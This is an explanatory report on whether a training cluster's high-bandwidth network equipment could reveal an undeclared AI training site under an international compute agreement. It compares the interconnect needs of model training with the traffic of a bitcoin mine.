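# High-bandwidth networking as evidence of a hidden AI training cluster

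## The detection problem and the parts of a cluster's network

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are buildings or campuses full of specialised chips that all work on one job. The chips constantly pass results to each other, so a cluster needs a fast internal network of switches, optical modules and fibre. Making, shipping and installing that equipment can each leave a record. If governments agree to limit the training of large models, these records might help to expose a disguised cluster.

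Suppose an agreement caps the computation that anyone may use to train a single model and requires its members to declare every site large enough to break the cap. A government notices an undeclared site that draws 130 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would use, according to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The owner says it is a bitcoin mine. Another owner might claim to run a factory, or might openly run a commercial cloud but understate the number of AI chips inside. The lawful activity that the owner claims is the cover story, and the detection problem is to test it without a reliable count of the chips.

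Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, focus on detecting two violations: a training run beyond the agreed limit, and a data centre that exceeds a cap on computing capacity or networking. They warn that a state could disguise a data centre as another energy-intensive facility, such as a power plant.

The premise that chips can escape the count is realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and many of the untraced chips probably belong to smaller firms with nothing to hide. Even so, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, enough to fill the site in the example.

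No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official texts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

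Verification is still mostly a research subject. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified with present means but could be after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

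### Accelerators, servers and racks

A cluster does its computing on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends. Large models need many of them. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), takes at least 102 Nvidia H100s just to hold the parameters and the extra values that training stores for them. Finishing the training in 60 days takes about 18,500. Meta reports that it used more than 16,000.

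Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, often eight to a server, and operators stack the servers in racks. Some newer products are sold as whole racks. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, one of the systems in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerators on 18 trays and nine more trays for switches.

The most useful public description of a whole site comes from Meta's own engineers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) documents a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators in five buildings. The site is close in size to the imagined bitcoin mine, and its network is typical enough to show what such a mine would have to contain if it were really a training cluster.

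### The path from one chip to another

Say that one accelerator at the Meta site has computed a block of corrections to the model, and that another accelerator needs them.

If the two chips are close together, the data goes over the scale-up network, the very fast, short links that join accelerators within a server or rack, often over copper. Nvidia's version is NVLink. In the GB300 rack, each of the 72 accelerators has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip in the rack, and can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the other 71. A scale-up network can also extend beyond one rack. Meta builds its groups of 72 from two racks of 36 joined by trunk cables, and Xu and colleagues define scale-up by its high bandwidth and low, predictable delay, with no fixed number of chips.

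Data for a chip outside the group leaves through a network card. Meta installed enough cards to give each accelerator 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second on this path. That is twice what Nvidia's reference design provides, but a small fraction of the speed inside the group. The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the operating system copies the data several times on the way. With RDMA, the card on one machine reads directly from memory and the card on the other writes directly into memory, which in GPU clusters can be the accelerator's own (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026).

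A network card sends and receives electrical signals, which copper cables can carry only a few metres at the speeds AI clusters use. For longer distances, the operator uses optical fibre with a transceiver plugged in at each end. An optical transceiver is a small module that converts electrical signals to light and back, at 400, 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second in current AI clusters.

The device at that far end is a switch, which reads the address on each packet of data and forwards it. One switch has too few ports for tens of thousands of accelerators, so operators arrange switches in layers. Meta's site has three layers, with rack switches at the bottom, fabric switches above them and spine switches at the top. A packet on the longest route passes through five switches, going up through a rack switch and a fabric switch to a spine switch, then down through another fabric switch and another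 rack switch. Every optical link on the route needs a transceiver at both ends.

These layers make up the switch fabric, which lets any server in the cluster send data to any other. The cards, transceivers, fibre and switches together form the scale-out network. "Interconnect" refers to both this network and the scale-up links.

The amount of this equipment in a cluster depends partly on its designers' choices. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, describes a network that spans several buildings and is divided into zones. Capacity is lower between zones than within them, a common way to save money called oversubscription. Meta accepted a ratio of 7 to 1 for the network behind its Llama 3 models and paid for 2.8 to 1 in the newer one. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has a "rails-only" layout, which saves on switches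 by leaving out some of the possible routes between servers. This slightly reduces speed unless the software keeps its traffic on the remaining routes. An investigator who knew the number of switches could therefore estimate the number of accelerators only roughly.

### The ordinary network alongside

A training cluster also has a second network, called the front end, of a kind that every data centre has. It brings in training data, carries copies of the partly trained model to storage, and connects the site to its managers and users. The network described in the previous paragraphs is the back end, which carries only the training job's traffic. Avesani and colleagues use the industry terms "north-south" for traffic in and out of the cluster and "east-west" for traffic among the accelerators.

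Operators often keep the front-end and back-end networks physically separate. The AMD cluster does this so that a burst of storage traffic cannot delay training. At Meta's site, the front end provides 200 gigabits per second per accelerator, compared with 800 on the back end.

Detection depends on the back end. Bitcoin mines, factory offices and web hosts all connect to the outside world, so a router in any of them wouldn't be suspicious. A second network that provides several hundred gigabits per second for every chip, with most of its capacity used inside the cluster, is much harder to explain in a bitcoin mine. The layout and quantity of equipment distinguish the two networks, so a single Ethernet switch on a shipping invoice could be for either.

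Two families of technology dominate the back end, InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand is a dedicated system with its own cards, links and switches, and it has RDMA built in. Both supercomputer centres and AI companies use it. For example, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes servers that each have eight Nvidia B300 accelerators and eight 800-gigabit InfiniBand links, one per accelerator. Ethernet is the standard in ordinary data centres. Back-end networks add RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) to it, which wraps the same direct memory transfers in normal internet packets. Meta's network for more than 100,000 accelerators uses RoCE.

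The choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet affects how strong the evidence from purchases is. InfiniBand has a narrow set of buyers, so a large order for a supposed cryptocurrency mine would look odd. Ethernet equipment is common, so an investigator would have to rely on its speed and quantity. Links inside the rack vary even more. Xu and colleagues compare eleven families of these scale-up links, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, ByteDance and others, and a watch list based on Nvidia's parts would cover some of them poorly.

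### Evidence from a distance and evidence from purchases

Most proposals for finding hidden clusters start with remote observation. Satellite images show cooling equipment on roofs and in yards, infrared sensors pick up waste heat, and grid data may show a large load. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100), but might fail for smaller ones.

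A 130-megawatt site is well above the line, so its existence would not be secret, but its purpose might be. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, whether it is mining bitcoin or training a model, and a power reading limits how many chips the site could be running but doesn't show what kind they are. Large sites are also common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate, from a source published in 2023, of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts.

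The network would help to settle what a cluster is for, but it is almost invisible from above because switches sit in racks, fibre runs under floors and over ceilings, and a transceiver fits in the palm of a hand. Outsiders have to learn of it from purchase and shipping records, from people who sold or installed the equipment, or by going inside. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly distinguish physical detection from information gathering, which includes sales records and whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists hardware vendors, operators and air-conditioning technicians among the many people who are bound to know of a data centre.

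These routes differ in how much cooperation they require. Wasil and colleagues class customs analysis and whistleblowers as "national technical means", methods that a government can use without the consent of the state it suspects. Inspection requires that consent. The routes also differ in what they reveal. An invoice may identify a buyer without showing which building the goods ended up in, whereas a satellite image shows a location. An investigator would want to find a place that uses the power, a buyer who acquired the equipment, and some link between them.

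Governments already take an interest in the trade in networking equipment for other reasons. In August 2026, industry officials said the Trump administration was considering a ban on imports of Chinese optical transceivers as a security risk, according to E&E News' *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*. Using this trade for verification is a less developed idea. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements into categories. Satellite surveillance appears in six of the eight agreements, but trade in networking equipment is not one of the categories.

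### The main positions

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) sets out the premise that large-scale training needs sustained, high-bandwidth communication among many chips, while running a finished model for users needs far less. If that is right, a large high-speed network at a site with no declared AI work is a strong sign of a training cluster. Supporters of this idea can add that records would reveal the network, much as Wasil and colleagues expect customs data to show a surge in critical components beyond what a region's declared facilities need.

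One objection is that commercial clouds buy the same switches and modules for lawful work, so the equipment's presence does not show whether a cluster is permitted or forbidden. Another is that a state with its own manufacturers need not import anything, so customs officers would have nothing to record. The most far-reaching objection is to the premise that training needs this equipment. Developers can do without much of it if they can split training among groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally, over slow links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call such methods the primary threat to their assumption, and Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which training across several distant data centres loses very little efficiency.

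The rival view is that governments should track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, so a monitor could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. They expect chip tracking to work however small clusters become, and the search for hidden sites to fail first.

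## Why training chips must exchange so much data

The premise that large-scale training needs fast links among many chips comes from the way companies normally train models.

Training adjusts a model's parameters over many steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, compare its predictions with the real text, and work backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient. The gradient has one number for each parameter, indicating how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The chips then use the gradient to update the parameters. In conventional, synchronous training, no chip starts the next step until the update is complete, and the update depends on the work of all the chips.

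For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in steps of 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the main phase, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. These figures imply that each step took about six seconds, so the chips had to combine their work that often for roughly two months.

### Four ways to divide the work

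Data parallelism is the simplest way to use more chips. Several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch, so they compute different gradients, which must be added together before the update. This operation, called an all-reduce, happens once per step and involves a number for every parameter in the model. The data usually travels over the scale-out network because the copies sit in different servers.

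Engineers also have to split each copy of the model across chips, because the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about ten times the memory of an H100.

Tensor parallelism cuts up the individual tables of parameters within a layer. Each chip multiplies the data by its own piece of the table and gets a partial result, and the chips need an all-reduce to turn these into a full result before they can go on. They do this in every layer, on the way forward and again on the way back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the traffic per chip and step as

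4 × L × b × d × (N − 1)/N numbers,

where L is the number of layers the chip works on, b the tokens its copy of the model handles per step, d the quantity of numbers that represent one token, and N the number of chips sharing each layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, L is about 8, b is 131,072, d is 16,384 and N is 8, which makes about 118 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The chips can do little else while they wait for it. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the transfers would add more than two seconds to a six-second step. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, where NVLink cuts the time to a fraction of a second.

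Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a few consecutive layers of the model. One stage sends its results to the next, and on the backward pass the gradients of those results go back to the stage that sent them. This traffic is light enough for the scale-out network to carry easily. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 4.3 gigabytes cross each boundary between stages per step in each direction, or half a gigabyte per chip if the eight chips on each side share the traffic.

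The main drawback of a pipeline is idle time. Later stages cannot start until the first results arrive, so engineers split the batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the chips are idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, which is 48 percent for 16 stages and 16 pieces. Engineers can reduce this by interleaving, which gives each stage several separate sets of layers, so that every piece goes through the pipeline several times. Four rounds would cut the idle time to 19 percent but roughly quadruple the traffic, which makes interleaving less attractive on a slow network. Meta used interleaving for Llama 3. Some newer schedules remove nearly all the idle time but need more memory.

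Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts") and a small router that picks one or a few for each token. The experts are on different chips, so any chip may have to send tokens to any other and get the results back. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) classifies this exchange as an all-to-all operation, whose duration depends mainly on bandwidth. The exchange is repeated in every layer that has experts. The traffic stays on the scale-up network if the experts fit within one server or rack, and otherwise goes over the scale-out network.

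Large runs combine several of these methods, and engineers assign the most demanding traffic to the fastest links. For Llama 3, they gave the fastest links to tensor parallelism, followed by a method for splitting up very long texts, then pipeline parallelism, and finally data parallelism. Data parallelism can work over the longest distances because chips can send much of its traffic while they are calculating. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes the same pattern in Meta's later work, where data-parallel traffic often overlaps well with computation but chips often have to wait for tensor-parallel traffic.

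### The traffic of an all-reduce

Suppose that N workers each hold a gradient of size G and all of them need the sum. In the common ring method, the workers form a circle and cut their gradients into N equal pieces. In the first round, every worker sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. In the second round, the neighbour passes this running total on to the next worker, and so on. After N − 1 rounds, each worker holds one piece that includes everybody's contribution. The workers then pass the finished pieces around the circle, and after another N − 1 rounds everyone has all of them. Each worker has sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size G/N, for a total of

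2(N − 1)/N × G.

Workers that only exchange messages with each other cannot do better than this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove it by counting the messages needed to sum a single number across N workers. At least N − 1 messages must pass before any worker can know the full sum, and each of the other N − 1 workers then needs at least one more message. The only way to reduce the traffic is to have the switches do the adding, which can roughly halve it. *DMuon-2* (2026) notes that Nvidia's switch chips can already do this inside an H100 server.

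When N is large, the result is close to 2G, so adding more copies of the model hardly changes how much each chip sends. But if the batch stays the same size, each copy has less to calculate per step, so the chip has less time to send about the same amount of data.

Meta split each copy of its model over 128 chips (eight-way tensor parallelism times 16 pipeline stages) and trained 128 copies at once. The model's 16-bit gradients total 810 gigabytes, so each chip's share is 810/128, or about 6.3 gigabytes. The all-reduce makes each chip send nearly twice that, about 12.7 gigabytes per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, each chip sends an average of about 10 gigabits per second.

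The real run needed somewhat more because Meta added up the gradients as 32-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors. This doubles the data sent in the first half of the all-reduce and brings the total to about 19 gigabytes if the second half stays at 16 bits. Over a six-second step, that averages about 25 gigabits per second, far less than the 400 gigabits per second of the link Meta gave every chip.

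### Why the links are so much faster than the average

Training needs fast links partly because much of the data becomes ready near the end of each step. A layer's gradient is final only when the last piece of the batch has come back through that layer. Over a 10-gigabit link, 12.7 gigabytes would take about 10 seconds to send. If the chips could do nothing in the meantime, a 10-second step would become a 20-second step, wasting half the cluster's capacity. Over a 400-gigabit link, the transfer takes a quarter of a second. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) reports measurements showing that even a small image-recognition model produces traffic with long quiet periods and sudden bursts.

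Engineers can reduce the bursts of traffic by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips are still working on others. But the program that handles the communication also runs on the chips and occupies some of their processing units, so those units are unavailable for training until the transfer ends.

Synchronous training also makes the whole cluster wait for its slowest link. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues describe a production run on 50,000 accelerators at OpenAI in which one optical transceiver repeatedly lost its connection for about a minute. The transceiver served only three of the job's roughly 12,500 servers, but the entire job's throughput fell by about 25 percent. An operator therefore needs enough spare capacity to keep links fast when they are congested or partly fail.

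Data-parallel traffic also shares the network card with pipeline traffic and, in many newer models, expert traffic. Expert traffic strains the network more than pipeline traffic does, because the chips must exchange tokens many times within a step and cannot delay every exchange until the network is free.

Finally, fast links cost less than leaving accelerators idle. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that networking makes up roughly 20 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. A company that halved that expense by buying slower links would lose more than it saved if its chips then sat idle for a fifth of the time.

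### What slower links cost in idle chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled how large a training run can become before data movement slows it down. They measure size in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications) and assume that the run must finish in three months. A program searches for the best combination of the four kinds of parallelism. The limit is the size at which chips fall below 80 percent of the speed that one chip can sustain by itself. For H100s in eight-chip servers with 400-gigabit links, the limit for a model without experts is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 500 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

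The limit exists because a larger run needs more chips to finish on time, so each chip or server gets a smaller piece of the model. If a server's square block of parameters shrinks to half its width, the arithmetic falls to a quarter but the data to exchange falls only to half. Below a certain width, the server spends longer communicating than calculating. This minimum width is inversely proportional to link speed, and the largest efficient run is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the minimum width. By this formula, halving the speed of the links would cut the largest efficient run to a sixteenth. If links as fast as NVLink joined all the chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the limit would rise twentyfold to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and further gains would require shorter delays as well as more bandwidth. They warn that such estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or 100.

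Training beyond the limit is still possible, but it wastes chips. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, the share of time chips spend on useful work is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of their number, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. The owner of a hidden cluster might accept this if fast links were harder to get than chips, though the extra chips would need power and make the site easier to notice.

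Bonato and colleagues used recordings of real jobs to calculate how long a step would take on faster or slower networks. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 128 accelerators, increasing bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halves the time per step. Increases beyond 800 gigabits per second bring little further gain. They also report that a step takes nearly 30 times as long at 20 gigabits per second as at the baseline, which they give elsewhere as 200. This figure is doubtful, because in a calculation of this kind a tenfold cut in bandwidth can make a step at most ten times longer. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, though a slower network clearly makes steps longer.

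The other large example counts against the premise. Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model from xAI, ran on 4,096 accelerators, and its time per step hardly depends on bandwidth because calculation takes up most of it. Delay matters much more. If a message between servers took a millisecond instead of four microseconds, each step would take about 31 seconds instead of 11. Links between data centres typically have delays of about that length, so spreading the chips across a region would slow the job even with plenty of bandwidth.

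Both results assume that the software keeps the communication schedule it used on the original network. An engineer with slow links would rearrange the job and probably lose less performance. But the calculations also leave out congestion, which would make slow networks worse. Training therefore does need bandwidth, but the amount varies, and no single speed separates a network that can train large models from one that can't.

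### Llama 3's network and its successors

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on part of a cluster with about 24,000 H100s. Each rack held 16 accelerators in two servers under one switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 accelerators, all of which could send at the full 400 gigabits per second at once. A third layer joined eight pods. Only this layer was oversubscribed, by 7 to 1, which left about 57 gigabits per second for each accelerator if all of them sent data between pods at once.

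This layout suits the traffic. One copy of the model needed 128 accelerators, or eight racks, so a pod had room for 24 copies. Tensor and pipeline traffic could stay inside a pod, while data-parallel traffic, which averaged about 25 gigabits per second, could cross between pods. Meta designed its software and job scheduler to keep traffic between pods low. So even a conventional run did not need equally fast links everywhere.

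Newer clusters have faster and more uniform networks. Araujo and colleagues describe the network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It can connect up to 131,072 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second each, while a conventional three-layer network built from the same switches could connect only 65,536. The design splits each 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links, which go to eight separate networks. A switch with 64 fast ports can then serve as one with 512 slower ports, so two layers are enough. Any accelerator can reach any other at full speed, and the network needs a third fewer optical modules than a three-layer design with the same capacity.

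Araujo and colleagues report production runs on 50,000 and 75,000 accelerators. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), the system runs at a site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, and has helped to train several OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes a two-layer Ethernet network with 800 gigabits per second between accelerators. Microsoft placed the racks at its Wisconsin site on two storeys because distance between racks adds delay, according to its *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*.

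Google's TPU clusters instead connect their chips in a torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to its neighbours and passes on data meant for chips further away. In a three-dimensional torus, every chip has six such links. McClure and colleagues calculate that a torus is better for some operations and a layered switch network for others. Because chips in a torus are linked directly, an investigator who looked only for large numbers of Ethernet or InfiniBand switches could underestimate a cluster of this type.

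### How far the need depends on the method

The all-reduce formula gives the amount of data per exchange, and the training method determines how often exchanges happen. In the worked example, sending 12.7 gigabytes every 10 seconds requires an average of 10 gigabits per second. Low-communication training reduces this average by exchanging data less often. If the copies of the model in this example combined their work only every hundredth step, the average would fall to 0.1 gigabits per second, which an ordinary internet connection can handle.

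The saving applies only to traffic between copies of the model. The 128 chips that share one copy of Llama 3.1 405B would still exchange results in every layer of the model, so they would need NVLink inside their 16 servers and a reasonably fast network between servers. Dense links are therefore most clearly needed within the few racks that hold one copy, and less clearly needed in the upper layers of switches, which join many copies into one large cluster.

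Other changes in training method could also raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows slowly as models get larger. Research by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests faster growth, which would raise Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP on the same network. They consider this optimistic, but the increase is far greater than any they expect from better hardware. If a site has no dense network, an investigator can conclude that nobody is efficiently training a very large model there in the conventional way, but cannot rule out training by another method.

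## How a cluster's equipment differs from a mine's or a factory's

An operator that wants its accelerators to exchange data in fast bursts has to buy at least one fast port for each server, and usually one for each accelerator, plus enough switches to join all the ports. Every switch has a fixed number of ports, so the size and layout of a cluster largely determine how much equipment it needs. An investigator can estimate that amount with simple arithmetic and compare it with the networking equipment in a mine or a factory that draws the same power.

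### Counting the parts of a fat tree

Most large clusters use some version of a fat tree, a layered network that in its full form has the same total capacity between every pair of layers. If every switch has k ports, each bottom switch uses half of them for accelerators and half for links to the layer above. In a two-layer network, each top switch has one link to every bottom switch, so there can be at most k bottom switches, which serve k²/2 accelerators. A third layer raises the limit to k³/4. With 64-port switches, the limit is 2,048 accelerators for two layers and 65,536 for three.

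For N accelerators, each layer except the top needs 2N/k switches. The top layer needs only N/k because its switches have no links going up. A full fat tree with L layers therefore has

(2L − 1) × N/k switches

and L × N cables, since each layer adds one cable per accelerator.

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters of eight-accelerator servers, fits these formulas exactly. For 16,384 accelerators it specifies 1,280 switches (512 in the bottom layer, 512 in the middle and 256 at the top) and 49,152 cables. The servers have 16,384 network ports for this traffic, one per accelerator. If all the cables are fibre with a separate transceiver at each end, the cluster needs 98,304 transceivers.

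The Meta site with 83,000 accelerators needs far more network equipment. The back end alone has two 400-gigabit network cards per accelerator, or about 166,000 in all. Ardestani and colleagues allow for 5.75 back-end switches per 72 accelerators, or about 6,600 across the site. The formula gives nearly the same number, 6,500, for a three-layer network of 128-port switches. Meta set aside 8 to 9 percent of the site's power, or about 13 megawatts, for these switches.

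Other clusters use less network capacity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators with 400 gigabits per second each between racks, half of Meta's figure. DeepSeek economized much more on its network. Its cluster of 10,000 older A100 accelerators has only 122 switches, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). DeepSeek gave each eight-accelerator server a single port on the network and divided the cluster into two zones with a limited number of links between them. A design with a port for every accelerator would have needed 1,320 switches and cost about eleven times as much.

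### Transceivers per accelerator

If every cable is fibre with a transceiver at each end, a full fat tree with L layers needs 2L transceivers per accelerator. *Rail-only* (2023), a proposal for cheaper training networks, gives the numbers for 32,768 accelerators. A three-layer network needs 196,608 transceivers, or six per accelerator. With 256-port switches, two layers are enough, and the count falls to 131,072, or four per accelerator. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* describes a scenario in which Nvidia also assumed six per accelerator, or 2.4 million transceivers for 400,000 accelerators. Those transceivers alone would draw 40 megawatts.

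A fourth layer would raise the ratio to eight. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that nobody builds a full fat tree large enough to need one, because the optics would cost too much.

Real clusters often need fewer modules than the formula suggests, partly because one module can serve two cables. NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a parts list for 4,608 accelerators on a two-layer network, includes 4,608 single modules for the servers and 6,912 double ones for the switches. (The list prints one quantity as 2,034, almost certainly a misprint for 2,304.) That makes 2.5 modules per accelerator instead of four. A three-layer network of the same kind would need 3.5.

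An operator can avoid transceivers in the bottom layer of the network by placing a switch in the same rack as the servers and connecting them with copper cables, which reach at most 3 to 5 metres (Cankaya 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). Patel and Nishball calculate that this would replace 98,304 transceivers on the accelerators' side of a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. But this layout causes congestion, so Nvidia recommends connecting the eight accelerators in a server to eight different switches, which gives their traffic separate paths. Most of those switches are too far away for copper. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that AI clusters therefore tend to need optics even for the first link out of the server, where ordinary data centres use copper.

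Using copper inside the scale-up network does not reduce the need for optics in the scale-out network. Nvidia's rack of 72 accelerators has 5,184 copper cables between them, but Patel and Nishball (2024) point out in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* that it still has 72 ports for the scale-out network, one per accelerator, as in earlier servers. When Nvidia announced the rack, some investors had concluded that demand for optics would fall.

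Oversubscription, which gives the upper layers of a network less capacity than the layers below, reduces the number of transceivers in those upper layers. In the cluster that trained Llama 3, the top layer had one-seventh of full capacity. This reduces the cables per accelerator from three to about 2.1 and the transceivers from six to at most 4.3. Meta put a switch in every rack, so it could have used copper cables for the bottom layer, which would reduce the number of transceivers per accelerator to about 2.3.

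*InfiniteHBD* (2025) lists optical modules for several other designs. A Google cluster of 4,096 TPU v4 chips has 6,144, or 1.5 per chip. Google groups the chips into cubes of 64, four along each edge, and uses copper links inside each cube. Only the 96 links that leave each cube are optical. They run to switches that redirect the light itself, so the switches need no transceivers. Alibaba's network for 16,320 accelerators has 28,800 modules, or about 1.8 per accelerator, which is roughly what a two-layer network with copper in the bottom layer would need. A version of Nvidia's rack system that joins 576 accelerators into one scale-up network would use eight modules per accelerator for that network alone. Some of Huawei's systems also rely heavily on optics for scale-up.

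DeepSeek's cluster probably uses the fewest transceivers per accelerator of these examples. Its network has two layers and one port per server, which implies about four transceivers for every eight accelerators, or 0.5 per accelerator.

Co-packaged optics, a newer technology, could make transceivers a less reliable guide. They build the conversion to light into the switch, so the fibre plugs in directly and only the server end of the network needs separate modules. That would be about one per accelerator, however many layers the network has. Nvidia planned to sell InfiniBand switches of this type from early 2026 and Ethernet versions from the second half of the year. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack* lists the cloud company Lambda among the first customers and gives 1,440 switches for a cluster of 41,472 accelerators. The switches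 could still be counted, and 1,440 again matches the formula, for three layers of 144-port switches.

Most scale-out networks with pluggable optics have 1.5 to six transceivers per accelerator. An investigator who learned that a site had received 100,000 transceivers could infer a cluster of 17,000 to 67,000 accelerators, or more if the design used as few transceivers per accelerator as DeepSeek's.

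### The price of the network

Researchers assume very different prices for the same equipment. For a 400-gigabit transceiver, *Rail-only* uses $199, *InfiniteHBD* $360, *Opus* (2026) $719 and *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) $1,000. Some of the variation reflects how far the transceiver can send data. Patel and Nishball write that modules with a range of 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to about 50 metres, and that those for longer campus links cost more than ten times as much.

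*Rail-only* also gives a price of $694 per switch port. At the paper's prices, a full three-layer network for 32,768 accelerators costs about $153 million, or $4,700 per accelerator, and switches account for three-quarters of the total.

The network's share of a cluster's price depends on what the price includes. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the price of an eight-accelerator H100 server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with its share of storage, networking and other items. For a 72-accelerator GB200 rack, the figures are $3.1 million and $3.9 million. Everything except the servers makes up 21 to 24 percent of the higher price. Epoch AI counts all of this as networking in its cost model of a large data centre, which overstates the network's share.

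*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives costs for a cluster of 1,024 H100s, excluding storage. Nvidia's reference design costs about $318,000 per server, including $48,000 (15 percent) for the network and other shared items. With copper between the switch layers, 2-to-1 oversubscription and cheaper parts elsewhere, the total falls to about $283,000 per server, including about $27,000 (9 percent) for the shared items.

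Networking's share of the cost is even smaller if the total includes buildings and power equipment. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at 3 to 5 percent of the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, though *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* gives 10 percent as a common networking budget.

The network accounts for an estimated 10 to 20 percent of a cluster's hardware cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 accelerators and a power demand of 300 megawatts, had hardware worth $7 billion. At that rate, a 100-megawatt cluster would contain about $2.3 billion of hardware, including $230 million to $470 million of network equipment.

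### A bitcoin mine of the same power

Bitcoin mining is a guessing contest in which no guess depends on another. A mining machine takes a block header, 80 bytes that summarise a batch of transactions and refer to the previous batch. It changes a few of those bytes and runs the header through a hash function, a calculation that turns data into an unpredictable number. If the number is below a target, the machine has found a valid block. Otherwise it changes the bytes and tries again.

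Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the rewards. The pool's server sends each machine a work template, a message of one or two kilobytes with the data for building headers. The machine then makes trillions of guesses per second without communicating with anyone. Occasionally a guess meets an easier target set by the pool, and the machine reports it in a message of perhaps 200 bytes to show that it is working.

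If a mining machine receives a template every 30 seconds and reports a result every five seconds, its traffic is somewhat less than one kilobit per second. The accelerators that trained Llama 3.1 405B each sent an average of about 25 gigabits per second for data parallelism alone, more than 25 million times as much. Mining also doesn't require the machines to send anything to each other.

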